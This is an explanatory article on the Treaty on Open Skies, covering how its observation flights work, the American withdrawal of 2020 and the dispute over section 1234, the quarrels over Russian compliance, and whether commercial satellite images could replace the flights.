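# The Collapse of the Open Skies Treaty: The American and Russian Withdrawals of 2020 and 2021

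## How the treaty worked and how the United States left it

The Treaty on Open Skies is an arms control agreement that lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory and take photographs. At the start of 2020 it had 34 members, or state parties, from Canada and the United States across Europe to Russia. The flights let each member check what its neighbours' armed forces were doing, and any member could obtain the photographs. The United States left on 22 November 2020 and Russia on 18 December 2021, leaving 32 members.

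President Dwight Eisenhower proposed mutual overflights to the Soviet Union in 1955, before satellites existed, to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. Moscow refused because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), Soviet leaders saw overflights as espionage and expected the Americans to gain more from them. George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989, and 24 states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?* (Anderson and Vaddi, 2020) attributes the delay to slow ratification by Russia and several other signatories.

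### One flight from start to finish

The treaty text, available in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), sets the rules for observation flights, such as a British flight over an air base in western Russia. Canada and Hungary are the depositaries, the two governments that keep the originals and receive formal notices.

To fly over Russia, Britain must notify Russia and every other party at least 72 hours before its team expects to land at a Russian point of entry. Russia has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice, which covers the aircraft, the people on board and the approximate distance of the flight, but need not give the route. The British team gives the route in a mission plan after it arrives, and the flight may start no sooner than 24 hours later. Russia therefore has at least three days' notice of the team's arrival and about one day's notice of the route, which is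 enough time to suspend a sensitive exercise, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The flight must end within 96 hours of the team's expected arrival.

The mission plan may include any point on the host's territory, even in airspace that the host has declared hazardous. But the aircraft may not circle over one spot or cross its own path unless both sides agree, and it may not exceed a maximum distance, which is 5,000 kilometres for flights from Kubinka, near Moscow. It must also stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any country outside the treaty. Russia later invoked this rule to close off a strip along its border with Georgia's breakaway regions.

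The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and it has only three grounds for proposing them:

- weather that affects flight safety
- the condition of the airfields
- a plan that breaks the treaty's own rules

Secrecy is not one of the listed reasons for which the host may propose changes to the flight plan. If the route crosses hazardous airspace, the host must name the hazard, and it can then stop or coordinate the dangerous activity or suggest another altitude, route or time. No change may permanently prevent a place from being observed. If the two countries have not agreed on a plan within eight hours of the host receiving the original, the observing country can decline to fly, and the attempt does not count against any country's quota. The host may forbid a flight if it does not comply with the treaty or if the observing team arrives more than 24 hours late. The host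 must then send all the parties a written explanation within seven days.

Two Russian monitors and an interpreter fly with the crew, plus one more monitor for each station from which the crew operates a sensor. They may inspect the aircraft before take-off. The sensors have covers that open only from the outside, so the crew cannot take pictures on the way in or out. Russia may instead insist on supplying the aircraft, in which case the British put their own representatives on board.

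The treaty allows four kinds of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each, which is the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate. The limit is 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared line scanners and three metres for radar. Because a camera captures more detail from lower altitudes, the mission plan must keep the aircraft high enough to respect the limit. Every sensor must also be commercially available to all the parties. According to the Congressional Research Service, images of this quality give basic information about military forces but do not reveal sensitive details of, for example, electronic equipment.

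The recordings stayed on the aircraft until the flight was over, and the crew could not transmit anything from the air. Afterwards Britain and Russia each got a set, and any other party could request copies. The right to request copies mattered most to small states. Portugal had to accept only two flights a year and could conduct no more than two, but it could ask for the pictures from every American flight over Russia.

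### Quotas

Each party has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may conduct. The active quota may not exceed the passive quota. The United States had a passive quota of 42. Russia and Belarus, which the treaty treats as one group, shared a passive quota of 42. Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Canada, Turkey and Ukraine had 12 each.

These are maximums, and the number of flights actually distributed was much smaller. The parties agree on the distribution every year in the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna, which also handles disputes and approves changes to the sensors. The commission decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In the first distribution, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and they received four over the United States.

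That imbalance lasted. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *Future of Open Skies Remains Bleak*, counted nearly 200 American flights over Russia since 2002 and about 70 Russian flights over the United States. All the parties together had flown about 1,500 times by October 2019. Roughly four in five flights were therefore neither American flights over Russia nor Russian flights over the United States, which is relevant to whether the treaty could do without either country.

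### The American exit

Article XV makes it easy to leave the treaty. A party must give at least six months' notice to a depositary and to all the other parties, but it need not give a reason or show that anyone has broken the treaty. The depositaries must then convene a conference of the parties, between 30 and 60 days after the notice, "to consider the effect of the withdrawal", but the treaty gives the conference no power to refuse it.

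Eliot Engel, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, raised the first public alarm on 7 October 2019, when he wrote to the White House about reports that President Donald Trump was considering withdrawal. Two days later, the columnist Fred Kaplan traced the idea to John Bolton, who had pushed for it before leaving as national security adviser that September. According to Kaplan's account in the Arms Control Association's *Trump Poised to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*, White House staff kept pressing for withdrawal and got Trump to sign a memorandum.

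In early April 2020 the *Guardian* reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and Defense Secretary Mark Esper had decided to go ahead with the withdrawal. The National Security Council had planned meetings on the treaty for February and March, but the White House cancelled them, according to Reif and Bugos. According to reports at the time, the United States would give formal notice by the end of September.

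On 21 May 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would give notice of its withdrawal the next day. He accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, of refusing a flight over a military exercise in 2019, and of using its own flights to pick out targets in the West. He said the United States might "reconsider our withdrawal should Russia return to full compliance with the Treaty", as quoted in the European Leadership Network's *ELN brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Trump told reporters the same day that there was "a very good chance" of a new agreement.

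It is hard to say how seriously to take this. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a survey in the *American Journal of International Law*, records that White House aides indicated a change of course was unlikely. Some of Pompeo's demands also concerned the status of Crimea and of Georgia's breakaway regions, and Russia was not going to give those up within six months to keep the observation flights.

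The United States gave notice of its withdrawal on 22 May 2020. All 34 parties were represented at a conference 45 days later, on 6 July, which was held online because of the pandemic. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, lists the treaty's day-to-day functioning among the conference's subjects. Twelve European governments had already said they regretted the American decision, shared the concerns about Russia and would go on applying the treaty.

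On 12 November, after Joe Biden had won the presidential election, Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator of the treaty, made one last proposal to delay the American withdrawal. He suggested that the other parties pause the treaty one minute before midnight on 21 November and ignore the American deadline until Biden took office and could rescind the notice. Diplomats in Vienna reportedly discussed the idea (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*), but the parties did not adopt it. The United States ceased to be a party on 22 November.

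### Section 1234 and the missing 120 days

The withdrawal complied with the treaty, but its legality under American law was at least doubtful. Congress had anticipated it and included section 1234 in the defence authorization act that Trump signed on 20 December 2019. The section required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress, at least 120 days before any notice of withdrawal went to the depositaries, that leaving was in the interest of national security and that the government had consulted the other parties.

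Pompeo and Esper wrote to Congress and affirmed both points, but they did so on 22 May, the day the notice went to the other parties. They explained that the president had decided not to wait.

| Step | As it happened | With the 120-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Congress | 22 May 2020 | 22 May 2020 |
| Notice to the parties | 22 May 2020 | 19 September 2020 |
| Exit takes effect | 22 November 2020 | 19 March 2021 |

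Had the administration followed the schedule required by section 1234, Biden would have taken office on 20 January 2021 with two months left before the withdrawal took effect, and could have cancelled it. To comply and still leave the treaty before the inauguration, the administration would have had to notify Congress by about 22 March 2020. The secretaries told Congress that waiting another 120 days would be contrary to national security. That claim seems hard to reconcile with reports from April that the notice would come around September anyway.

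Trump had written in his signing statement for the act that he read provisions of this kind as covering only cases where advance notice was "feasible and consistent with the President's exclusive constitutional authorities". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice is binding on the executive branch, told the White House in May that the waiting period was unconstitutional. It set out its full argument on 22 September in *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020).

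The office reasoned that the Constitution gives the president the executive power and lets only him speak for the country to foreign governments. Using a right that a treaty grants, such as the right to leave, is part of executing the treaty, and giving notice is an act of diplomacy, so both belong to the president alone. On this view, Congress may not extend the six months of Article XV to ten, or make consultation with other governments a condition of leaving, since consultation is also diplomacy. The office cited *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that only the president can recognise foreign states and struck down a law that made him contradict himself on Jerusalem. It added that it knew of no treaty that had stayed in force because Congress wanted it and the president did not.

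In a letter to Pompeo on 28 May, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already rejected the claim that the Constitution entitled the president "to violate statutory law", and had written that Congress needed proper notice to do its own constitutional work. Senior Senate Democrats wrote in a letter from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the message of 22 May "obviously does not satisfy the law", but the committee's Republican chairman supported the withdrawal.

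The president's case was weaker on the merits than the opinion suggested. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) notes that the majority in *Zivotofsky* expressly declined to give the president exclusive authority over all diplomatic relations. It is also unclear whether delaying a message forces the president to contradict it. The history is mixed, since the Office of Legal Counsel itself describes how presidents ended treaty commitments on Congress's instructions in 1883 and 1915. Section 1234 may have been the first law of its kind, in which case no court had ever struck down a similar one.

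A month before the notice, Anderson and Vaddi had explained why it would be hard to get a court to decide the question. A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of its own that a court can put right, and it is hard to see whom the end of observation flights injures in that way. Courts had consistently turned away individual members of Congress who challenged treaty withdrawals. Congress as a whole would have been a better plaintiff, but both chambers would have had to authorise the suit, which was unlikely while the Senate committee's chairman was applauding the exit.

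In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Jimmy Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan, but it did not decide who has the power to end a treaty. Four justices considered the dispute a political question that courts should not resolve. Justice Lewis Powell voted to dismiss because he found the dispute not ripe, as Congress had not yet acted against the president.

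By 2020 Congress had legislated on withdrawal, and lawyers disagreed about the legal effect. *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Krepon, 2020) includes an analysis by David Koplow of Georgetown Law, who thought section 1234 would put the constitutional question squarely before the courts if either chamber sued. The Supreme Court has described a president's power as at its "lowest ebb" when he defies a statute, but Koplow still found the outcome difficult to predict. Anderson and Vaddi expected judges to avoid the question. Section 1234 orders the secretaries to notify Congress but does not expressly forbid withdrawal before they do so. The first House version would have banned spending defence money on withdrawal unless certain conditions were met, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

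The Justice Department's own reading of section 1234 would have helped a plaintiff challenging the withdrawal. Its Office of Legal Counsel rejected the softer interpretation and concluded that the law effectively barred the president from giving notice until the 120 days were up. But a plaintiff would still have needed standing, and the withdrawal took effect without a court ruling on the section.

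Congress later passed a stricter law on leaving NATO. Since 2023, the president has been forbidden to withdraw the United States from the alliance without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* describes the statute as the first of its kind and finds it in tension with the Open Skies opinion. In Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, a former Office of Legal Counsel lawyer predicts, based on the 2020 opinion, that the office will tell Trump he can leave NATO anyway.

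## The dispute over Russian violations

The Trump administration justified leaving the treaty by citing Russia's conduct. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* quotes Pompeo, who accused Moscow of acting as if it could "turn its obligations off and on at will" and refused to stay just to keep up "an empty façade of cooperation". Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state for international security, told reporters that Russia regarded its legal duties as "something akin more to guidelines or options". The Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* added that years of American and allied efforts had not stopped the violations.

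A month later Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, set the dispute in a longer history. He argued that Moscow keeps its arms control promises when relations with Washington are good and disregards some of them when relations are bad, which is when they matter most. His examples include a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the 2018 nerve agent attack in Britain. But he also reported that Russia consistently complied with its treaties on strategic nuclear weapons, including New START, while relations worsened over the same years, so the pattern is less regular than he argued.

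European governments accepted most of the evidence of Russian violations but disagreed that it justified withdrawal. In the German Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on America's announcement that it intends to withdraw* (2020), Heiko Maas acknowledged difficulties with Russia's implementation but said they did not justify leaving the treaty, and that he and his French, Polish and British colleagues had repeatedly told Pompeo so. Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, took the same position in *Open Skies Treaty* (2020), a statement from the EEAS, the Union's diplomatic service, urging Russia to return to full implementation and the United States to reconsider.

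Accounts of the joint European statement of 22 May list ten, eleven or twelve signatories because governments kept joining. The first version, the *Statement of the Foreign Ministries of Belgium, Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany* (2020) held by the Finnish parliament, has ten. The Luxembourg government's *Open Skies Treaty* (2020) adds Portugal, and the German Foreign Office's *Statement of the Foreign Ministries of Belgium, Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany* (2020) adds Greece, which makes twelve. The only Russian breach the statement names is the "undue restrictions to flights over Kaliningrad".

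Britain and Poland did not sign. Poland conceded in its own statement that efforts to bring Russia back into compliance "have proved unsuccessful", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. Jens Stoltenberg, the secretary general of NATO, blamed Russia, saying its "selective implementation" had undermined the treaty. He recalled that the allies had demanded full compliance at their summits in 2014, 2016 and 2018. He neither endorsed the American decision nor expressed regret over it, probably because the allies were divided over it.

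### Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised Russian exclave on the Baltic, between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited each observation flight from Kubinka to 500 kilometres over the region. Reif and Bugos (2020), in *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*, report that the Russian foreign ministry blamed a Polish flight earlier that year. The aircraft had flown back and forth over Kaliningrad and, by the ministry's account, disrupted the region's only international airport at serious cost. Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, puts that flight at 1,500 kilometres.

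The State Department set out the legal objection in its 2020 compliance report, which it publishes each year to assess whether countries are keeping their arms control obligations. Annex A of the treaty sets a single maximum distance for flights from Kubinka. The department gives this distance as 5,500 kilometres, 500 more than in the 1992 text. No provision lets the host set a smaller limit for one part of the route, and Decision 3/04 of the Open Skies Consultative Commission bars the host from reducing the maximum.

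Russia maintains that the limit complies with the treaty. But its complaint about the airport is a weak defence because Article VI gives observation flights priority over regular air traffic and requires the host's controllers to assist them.

It is less clear how much of Kaliningrad the limit hides. An aircraft may still fly over any point in the region, provided that its whole route there stays within 500 kilometres (Heritage Foundation, 2020). The United States put the distance needed for full coverage at about twice that, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*. Russia's foreign ministry claims that Western countries can still photograph 77 to 98% of Kaliningrad in one flight, whereas Russia can photograph only 2.7% of Alaska.

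The American and Russian figures for Kaliningrad may both be roughly right. The treaty allows cameras that cover up to 50 kilometres on each side of the aircraft, so a short route can take in most of a small region, though at an angle and in less detail towards the edges. Alaska is more than a hundred times the size of Kaliningrad, and no single flight could cover much of it, so the comparison between them is misleading. The treaty leaves the choice of route to the observing country, so the limit would be unlawful even if it allowed 98% coverage.

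Russia enforced the limit consistently. In 2017 it rejected three American flight plans, and the crews flew shorter routes under protest. In 2019 three pairs of countries (Slovakia and Poland, Germany and Latvia, and the United States and Italy) tested the limit on shared flights, and Russia upheld it each time.

### Georgia, Crimea and the lost season of 2018

After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Since May 2010 it has refused flights within ten kilometres of its border with them. It relies on the treaty's rule about borders with non-members, in Article VI, Section II, paragraph 2. (Davis places this rule in Article IV, which concerns sensors.)

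If Abkhazia and South Ossetia are states, Russia is applying the rule correctly, because neither has joined the treaty. If they belong to Georgia, the rule does not apply, because the border is between two state parties. According to the State Department, every party except Russia considers them Georgian, which makes Russia's reading very hard to defend. But the other parties could not accept the closed strip, and Russia could not open it as a matter of right, without implicitly contradicting their own positions on whether the regions were independent.

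The military loss was probably small. Russia's foreign ministry argued that aircraft could photograph the strip without flying over it, which is plausible given the cameras' 50-kilometre reach. Sokov thinks the parties could have resolved the dispute or, at worst, left it as a permanent disagreement, like the one over Turkey's claims in Northern Cyprus.

Georgia retaliated in 2012 by banning Russian observation flights from its airspace. None of the treaty's grounds for forbidding a flight covers a general ban on one country. Russia calls the ban a violation, and Sokov agrees that it can be classed as one. The State Department described the ban in a note as a response to Russia's restriction and made no finding against Georgia.

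The dispute then stopped regular quota flights for all parties in 2018. When they met in 2017 to distribute the 2018 quotas, Russia asked for a flight over Georgia, and Georgia blocked the distribution, leaving the commission without a consensus. The parties agreed on a slightly changed distribution on 22 October 2018, and flights resumed in 2019.

Pompeo also complained that Russia had designated an airfield in Crimea, which it had seized from Ukraine in 2014, as a refuelling stop for observation aircraft. A foreign crew that used the airfield would have treated Crimea as Russian territory. This complaint was more about Crimea's status than about access to Russian territory, and the State Department did not include it among the three violations in its 2020 report.

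### The refused flight over Tsentr-2019

Russia's refusal of a flight over a military exercise is the hardest charge for it to answer, because the treaty exists to let other countries watch such activities. An American and Canadian team arrived in Russia on 16 September 2019 and submitted a flight plan with several passes over the Orenburg region, where Russia was about to hold its annual exercise, Tsentr-2019. The Russians supplied the usual notices to pilots, which showed no relevant closures. Both sides signed the plan on 17 September, after two minor changes to the route.

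On 19 September, after the team had completed the first segment, Russian officials said air traffic control would not permit the second. Several hours later they produced a notice, apparently published on 16 September, that restricted flights within a 150-kilometre ring around Orenburg airfield.

The team first offered to spend less time over the exercise, but Russia refused. The team then offered to fly at 37,000 feet as well, although the notice allowed any aircraft above 27,000 feet. Russia refused again, citing safety. The State Department pointed out that an airliner could have flown the same path. The team left the country without observing the area.

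Russia argued that the exercise had filled the airspace and made the flight unsafe. It offered to let the team fly after the exercise had ended in the area, which would have been outside the treaty's 96-hour window. But a host may propose another time only during planning, and both sides had already signed this plan. A later flight over Orenburg would have addressed the safety concern, but the team would have missed the exercise it had come to observe.

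### The American limits

The United States had meanwhile imposed restrictions of its own. The State Department dates three measures to September 2017:

- a maximum of 900 kilometres for flights over the Hawaiian Islands
- an end to the waivers that had exempted observation flights from some American aviation rules
- an end to overnight stays at certain refuelling airfields

The department described these measures as reversible, compatible with the treaty and intended to push Russia back into compliance. In October 2017 Russia announced in return that it would drop several working arrangements the two countries made between 2006 and 2011, end overnight stays at three airfields for flights involving the United States and strictly apply its published air traffic rules.

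Secondary accounts differ on the dates and places. Reif and Bugos date the Hawaiian limit to 2016, while Davis and the compliance report date it to 2017. Reif and Bugos also describe restrictions over the missile defence site at Fort Greely in Alaska, as does Deep Cuts' *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The State Department's list does not mention Alaska separately.

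Russia made five accusations of its own, which *ELN Live Brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Shah, 2020) reproduces. One, dating from 2016, was that the United States had refused to provide enough intermediate airfields for a Russian An-30B aircraft to reach the country safely. Another was that the end of overnight stays at the Robins and Ellsworth bases left crews unable to fly the full permitted distance within safe working hours. Russia also objected to limits on altitude and to a rule that kept its aircraft within 24 nautical miles of the coast in the Aleutian Islands.

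The fifth accusation, about Hawaii, resembles the American complaint about Kaliningrad. Russia argued that the treaty sets maximum distances only for flights from designated Open Skies airfields, and that Hickam in Hawaii is only a refuelling airfield. Russia also calculated that, even if the treaty allowed a limit there, it would have to be at least 1,160 kilometres. The United States relied on special procedures in Annex E.

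The American measures cannot justify the Kaliningrad limit, which Russia had imposed three years earlier, but they weaken Pompeo's claim that the United States had met its obligations while Russia changed the rules to suit itself. They also show that Russia had faced some consequences for its conduct, though not enough to change it.

### Could diplomacy have worked?

In a letter to Pompeo and Esper on 22 June 2020, four Democratic senators cited Russia's former altitude restriction on flights over Chechnya as evidence that such disputes could be resolved. Russia did lift the restriction, but it had introduced it in 2002 and still had it in place in 2015, according to the State Department's 2016 compliance report, which the blog Vessel of Interest (2016) reproduces. The case is a reason for patience, but it doesn't show that other disputes would be resolved.

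Russia was more flexible about flights near the Georgian border. On 23 April 2018 it announced that, without giving up its legal position, it would again allow flights in the strip it had closed there. It would allow them permanently if Georgia accepted Russian flights in return. That September Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that Russia had resolved one violation and might resolve another, though it would not change its position on Kaliningrad, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*.

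But there were no regular flights that year, so the offer went unused. In April 2019 an American, Swedish and German team asked to fly in the strip, and Russia made it remove that part of the route. Sokov attributes the reversal to the lack of progress on Russian flights over Georgia. The State Department took it as proof that the violation continued. Both explanations fit the terms of the offer, which made lasting access depend on Georgia. Russia and Georgia could therefore conceivably have agreed to open their airspace while keeping their views on the status of the regions, but Georgia would have had to give up its strongest means of protest.

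In February 2020, Russia made its last concession by letting the United States, Estonia and Lithuania fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. James Gilmore, the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, called the flight "very cooperative" and reported that Russia had promised to be less reluctant about flights over its major exercises. Keeping that promise would have addressed the most serious charge against Russia.

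Ford dismissed the flight as "very slightly longer" and argued that Russia still treated its obligations as optional. He was right on the law, because Russia had not withdrawn the limit and could take back the five extra kilometres it had granted as a favour. Davis considers Russia's motives unclear and suggests that it may have timed the flight to influence the American debate. Still, the flight deserved a follow-up as a signal that Russia was willing to negotiate.

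The administration showed little interest in resolving the dispute. When a reporter asked Ford what Russia would have to do to return to compliance, he replied that this was "a fact pattern we'll have to deal with when we encounter it". Pompeo had just offered to reconsider the withdrawal if Russia complied fully, but without a list of the steps required, the offer seems to have had little substance.

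Ford's own paper describes a better way to respond to a violation. In the late 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It stayed in the treaty throughout but refused to conclude new strategic arms agreements until Moscow corrected the violation. The Soviets admitted the breach and began to dismantle the radar. Russia in 2020 may have been less willing to cooperate, but withdrawing from Open Skies could not reopen the airspace over Kaliningrad, and it ended the American right to fly over the rest of Russia.

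### From "concerns" to "violation"

The State Department had raised concerns about Russia's compliance with the Open Skies Treaty since its 2004 report, long before the Trump administration. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties, Closing Skies*, Rose Gottemoeller, President Barack Obama's under secretary for arms control, complained in June 2015 that American aircraft could not fly near the border between Russia and Ukraine. According to the 2016 compliance report, Russia also forced an American flight off its agreed route in 2014 because of a VIP's movements, and did something similar to a British flight in 2015.

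Yet for more than a decade the public reports stopped short of declaring Russia in violation. The first to do so was the report of April 2018, which was also the first that the Trump administration had drafted in full. The Defense Department dates the finding to 2017, probably because the report covers that year. Russia's conduct had hardly changed before the finding. The limit over Kaliningrad was by then four years old and the closed strip eight, and the 2016 report had already cited the same annex against the Kaliningrad limit. The refusal at Orenburg came more than a year after the 2018 report.

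The change was thus mainly one of judgement. Sokov, a researcher at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Nonproliferation, argues that the word "concerns" had left room to settle disputes while the flights continued, and that the word "violation" hardened the American position and hastened the withdrawal. Joe Biden's administration kept the finding, citing Russia's violations when it decided not to return to the treaty.

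Sokov puts only part of the blame on Trump. He thinks American support for the treaty had been eroding since Obama's presidency. Obama's officials were reportedly close to making a formal accusation against Russia in 2016, and that year the heads of the Defense Intelligence Agency and Strategic Command publicly complained about how much Russia learned from its flights. Congress had restricted money for flights, aircraft and sensors since 2014. In Sokov's view, the Obama administration did not set out to damage the treaty, but it used no political capital to defend it. It insisted on its own reading of every dispute and dismissed Russia's complaints, so Russia could clear its record only by conceding everything.

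Sokov sees the same course of events in the collapse of the INF Treaty, which the United States left in 2019: a public accusation, a demand for full compliance and then withdrawal. The comparison is too kind to Russia because, by Ford's account, Russia had deployed several battalions of a missile that the INF Treaty banned outright, which is far more serious than capping flight distance. Sokov is more persuasive on timing, where he also criticises Moscow. Russia treated the American complaints as routine and made its visible concession over Kaliningrad only when the Trump administration had already decided to withdraw.

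The finding of a violation did not persuade everyone in the Trump administration that the United States should withdraw. On 22 May 2018, a month after the new compliance report, Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote to a senator that the treaty was still in the country's "best interests" despite Russia's record. He wanted newer aircraft, because breakdowns and maintenance were among the reasons the United States flew only 64% of its scheduled flights over Russia in 2017. Mattis left the Pentagon at the start of 2019. Esper, who was defense secretary by 2020, signed the letter telling Congress that the United States was leaving the treaty.

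## Whether satellites could replace the flights

The Trump administration also argued that the United States would lose little by leaving, because private companies now sold satellite images that did the same job. In PBS NewsHour's *U.S. points to Russian treaty violations as cause for American withdrawal* on 21 May 2020, Marshall Billingslea, the president's special envoy for arms control, said technology had passed by "the world of wet film and antiquated aircraft". He said anyone could download "in a matter of seconds" commercial images that served the original purpose of building confidence in Europe.

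Billingslea was right about image sharpness. By the mid-2010s, the best commercial satellites roughly matched the treaty's 30-centimetre limit. But this made little difference to the United States, whose spy satellites were already better when it signed the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, most analysts at the time expected the flights to add little to what satellites provided, and supporters defended the treaty largely for its value to allies. By 2020 those allies could buy satellite pictures too, and the question was whether these were good enough to replace the flights.

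### The ageing American aircraft

The United States flew its missions with two OC-135Bs, built on airframes from the 1960s. Mattis, whose 2018 letter put completed flights over Russia at 64%, called the planes "ill-suited to extreme operating environments in Russia" (Reif, 2018, *GOP Takes Aim at Surveillance Treaty*). On a mission over Russia in 2016, an equipment failure forced one crew to make an unplanned landing. On the crew's second attempt to leave the country, a cabin fire forced an emergency landing (Bell and Wier, 2019, *Open Skies Treaty: A Quiet Legacy Under Threat*).

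Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, welcomed the withdrawal partly because it would save "nearly a quarter-billion dollars" on new aircraft, according to Connecticut Public's *Trump Administration Confirms U.S. Is Leaving Open Skies Surveillance Treaty*. The Heritage Foundation gives a similar figure for two aircraft with digital cameras. This one-off cost was less than a thousandth of annual American defence spending, and Congress had already appropriated nearly $150 million for the aircraft in 2018. The Air Force planned to request another $76 million for 2021, but the budget published in February 2020 left the money out, the Arms Control Association reports. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, where the existing aircraft were based, complained that omitting the money put their crews at greater risk.

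The treaty did not require wet film, which was a weakness of the American aircraft. According to *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (Graef, 2020), Russia and Romania were already using digital cameras, and Germany was testing a new aircraft. When the House of Representatives tried to block digital cameras for the American aircraft, the Trump White House objected that the ban would stop the country "keeping pace" with Russia. The White House objected again in 2018, when the House tried to cancel a $222 million request for new aircraft.

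Congress eventually allowed money for the cameras on two conditions, one of which was that the defense secretary certify that their images would be better than those available commercially. A camera that obeyed the treaty's 30-centimetre limit could hardly meet that condition on sharpness. By May 2020 the administration had changed its position, and Pompeo argued that new sensors would only "create further tension and distrust", as Sokov records. The aircraft were in poor condition, but by then the government had chosen not to replace them.

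The administration told allies that it was exploring ways to give them more images. In 2018, the House had asked for a plan, with cost estimates, to replace the treaty by sharing commercial images with every member except Russia. Reif and Bugos report that Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, said sensitive American images take time to declassify and allies have different rules for handling them. Commercial images avoid that delay, but he expected opponents to dismiss them as doctored or biased.

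### What the aircraft added

George Shultz, a former secretary of state, and others wrote in 2012 that the flights were the only way for countries without satellites to get timely overhead images, according to Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* (2016). That was less true by 2020, when those countries could buy commercial satellite images. The European Leadership Network's *Saving the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) therefore argued that aerial images were better than commercial ones, because aircraft could choose their route and fly beneath cloud, and all parties could trust the resulting images. The statement was by 16 retired commanders, ministers and officials, including a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

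The argument that aircraft had an advantage over satellites because they could fly below cloud is only partly convincing. Clouds block satellite cameras but not satellite radar, and private companies were already selling radar images. The treaty allowed observation aircraft to carry radar, but none had a certified set, so crews had to fly below the cloud to photograph the ground. The treaty also set a minimum height for each camera, so they couldn't always fly low enough.

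Bell and Wier overstate how much surprise observation flights achieve. They write that a country has three or four days' warning of a satellite pass but 24 hours' warning of a flight. However, the 24 hours applies only to the route, and the host can begin hiding equipment as soon as it hears that a team is coming. Bell and Wier also write that aircraft can double back for more pictures, but a crew needs the host's consent to cross its own path.

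The aircraft were better than satellites at following roads and railways. A satellite photographs a strip of ground along its orbit, which rarely matches the course of a railway, whereas an aircraft can follow the line for thousands of kilometres. An analyst could piece together the same railway from enough satellite passes, but more slowly. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that the United States and its allies used the flights to photograph Russian railways and learn how Russia might move troops and nuclear warheads. They also photographed the nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya and previewed places that American inspectors would visit under nuclear treaties.

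The defenders' best argument was that governments could show the pictures to anyone. Officials from both countries are present when technicians develop the film, and the host country has its own set of the images, so it cannot plausibly call them fake. Mattis wrote that such images were "verifiable and unclassified", and that in 2014 they had been a key visual aid in American talks with allies and Russia about Ukraine. According to Bell and Wier, the United States and its allies used more than ten flights that year to photograph Russian forces across thousands of square miles of Ukraine and Russia. In December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian vessels near the Sea of Azov, the United States and Ukraine used the treaty again.

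Bell and Wier add that many governments still distrusted American intelligence after the false claims about Iraq's weapons, which made jointly verified photographs more useful. The photographs were better for persuading third countries than for changing Russia's behaviour. Moscow denied for years that its troops were fighting in eastern Ukraine, whatever the photographs showed.

The flights also brought officers together. Kertysova (2021) argues in *Closing the Open Skies* that this may have been the treaty's greatest value, because Russian and NATO officers had to inspect an aircraft, agree on a route and spend hours in the same cabin. Satellites cannot replace this contact, but it is hard to say how much it mattered, because relations between Russia and NATO deteriorated badly while the officers kept meeting.

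### Who gained more from the flights

Defenders often said that the United States flew over Russia about three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on U.S. Withdrawal*, by a former energy secretary and a former senator, gives this figure and adds that other members made more than 500 further flights over Russia. Graef, cited by Sokov, counts 181 American flights over Russia and Belarus and 77 Russian flights over the United States, a ratio of about 2.4 to one. *Open Skies Help Keep the Peace With Russia*, a 2019 Wall Street Journal article by Shultz, Nunn and former defense secretary William Perry, credits the United States alone with more than 500 flights over Russia. That is almost certainly a mistake, because Bell and Wier give the same number for the United States and its allies together.

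The ratio shows that the United States used the treaty more than Russia did, but not that it learned more. An extra flight is worth less to a country with excellent satellites. The European Leadership Network's signatories conceded that the United States gained only limited intelligence from the treaty, and argued that it benefited mainly through the security of its allies.

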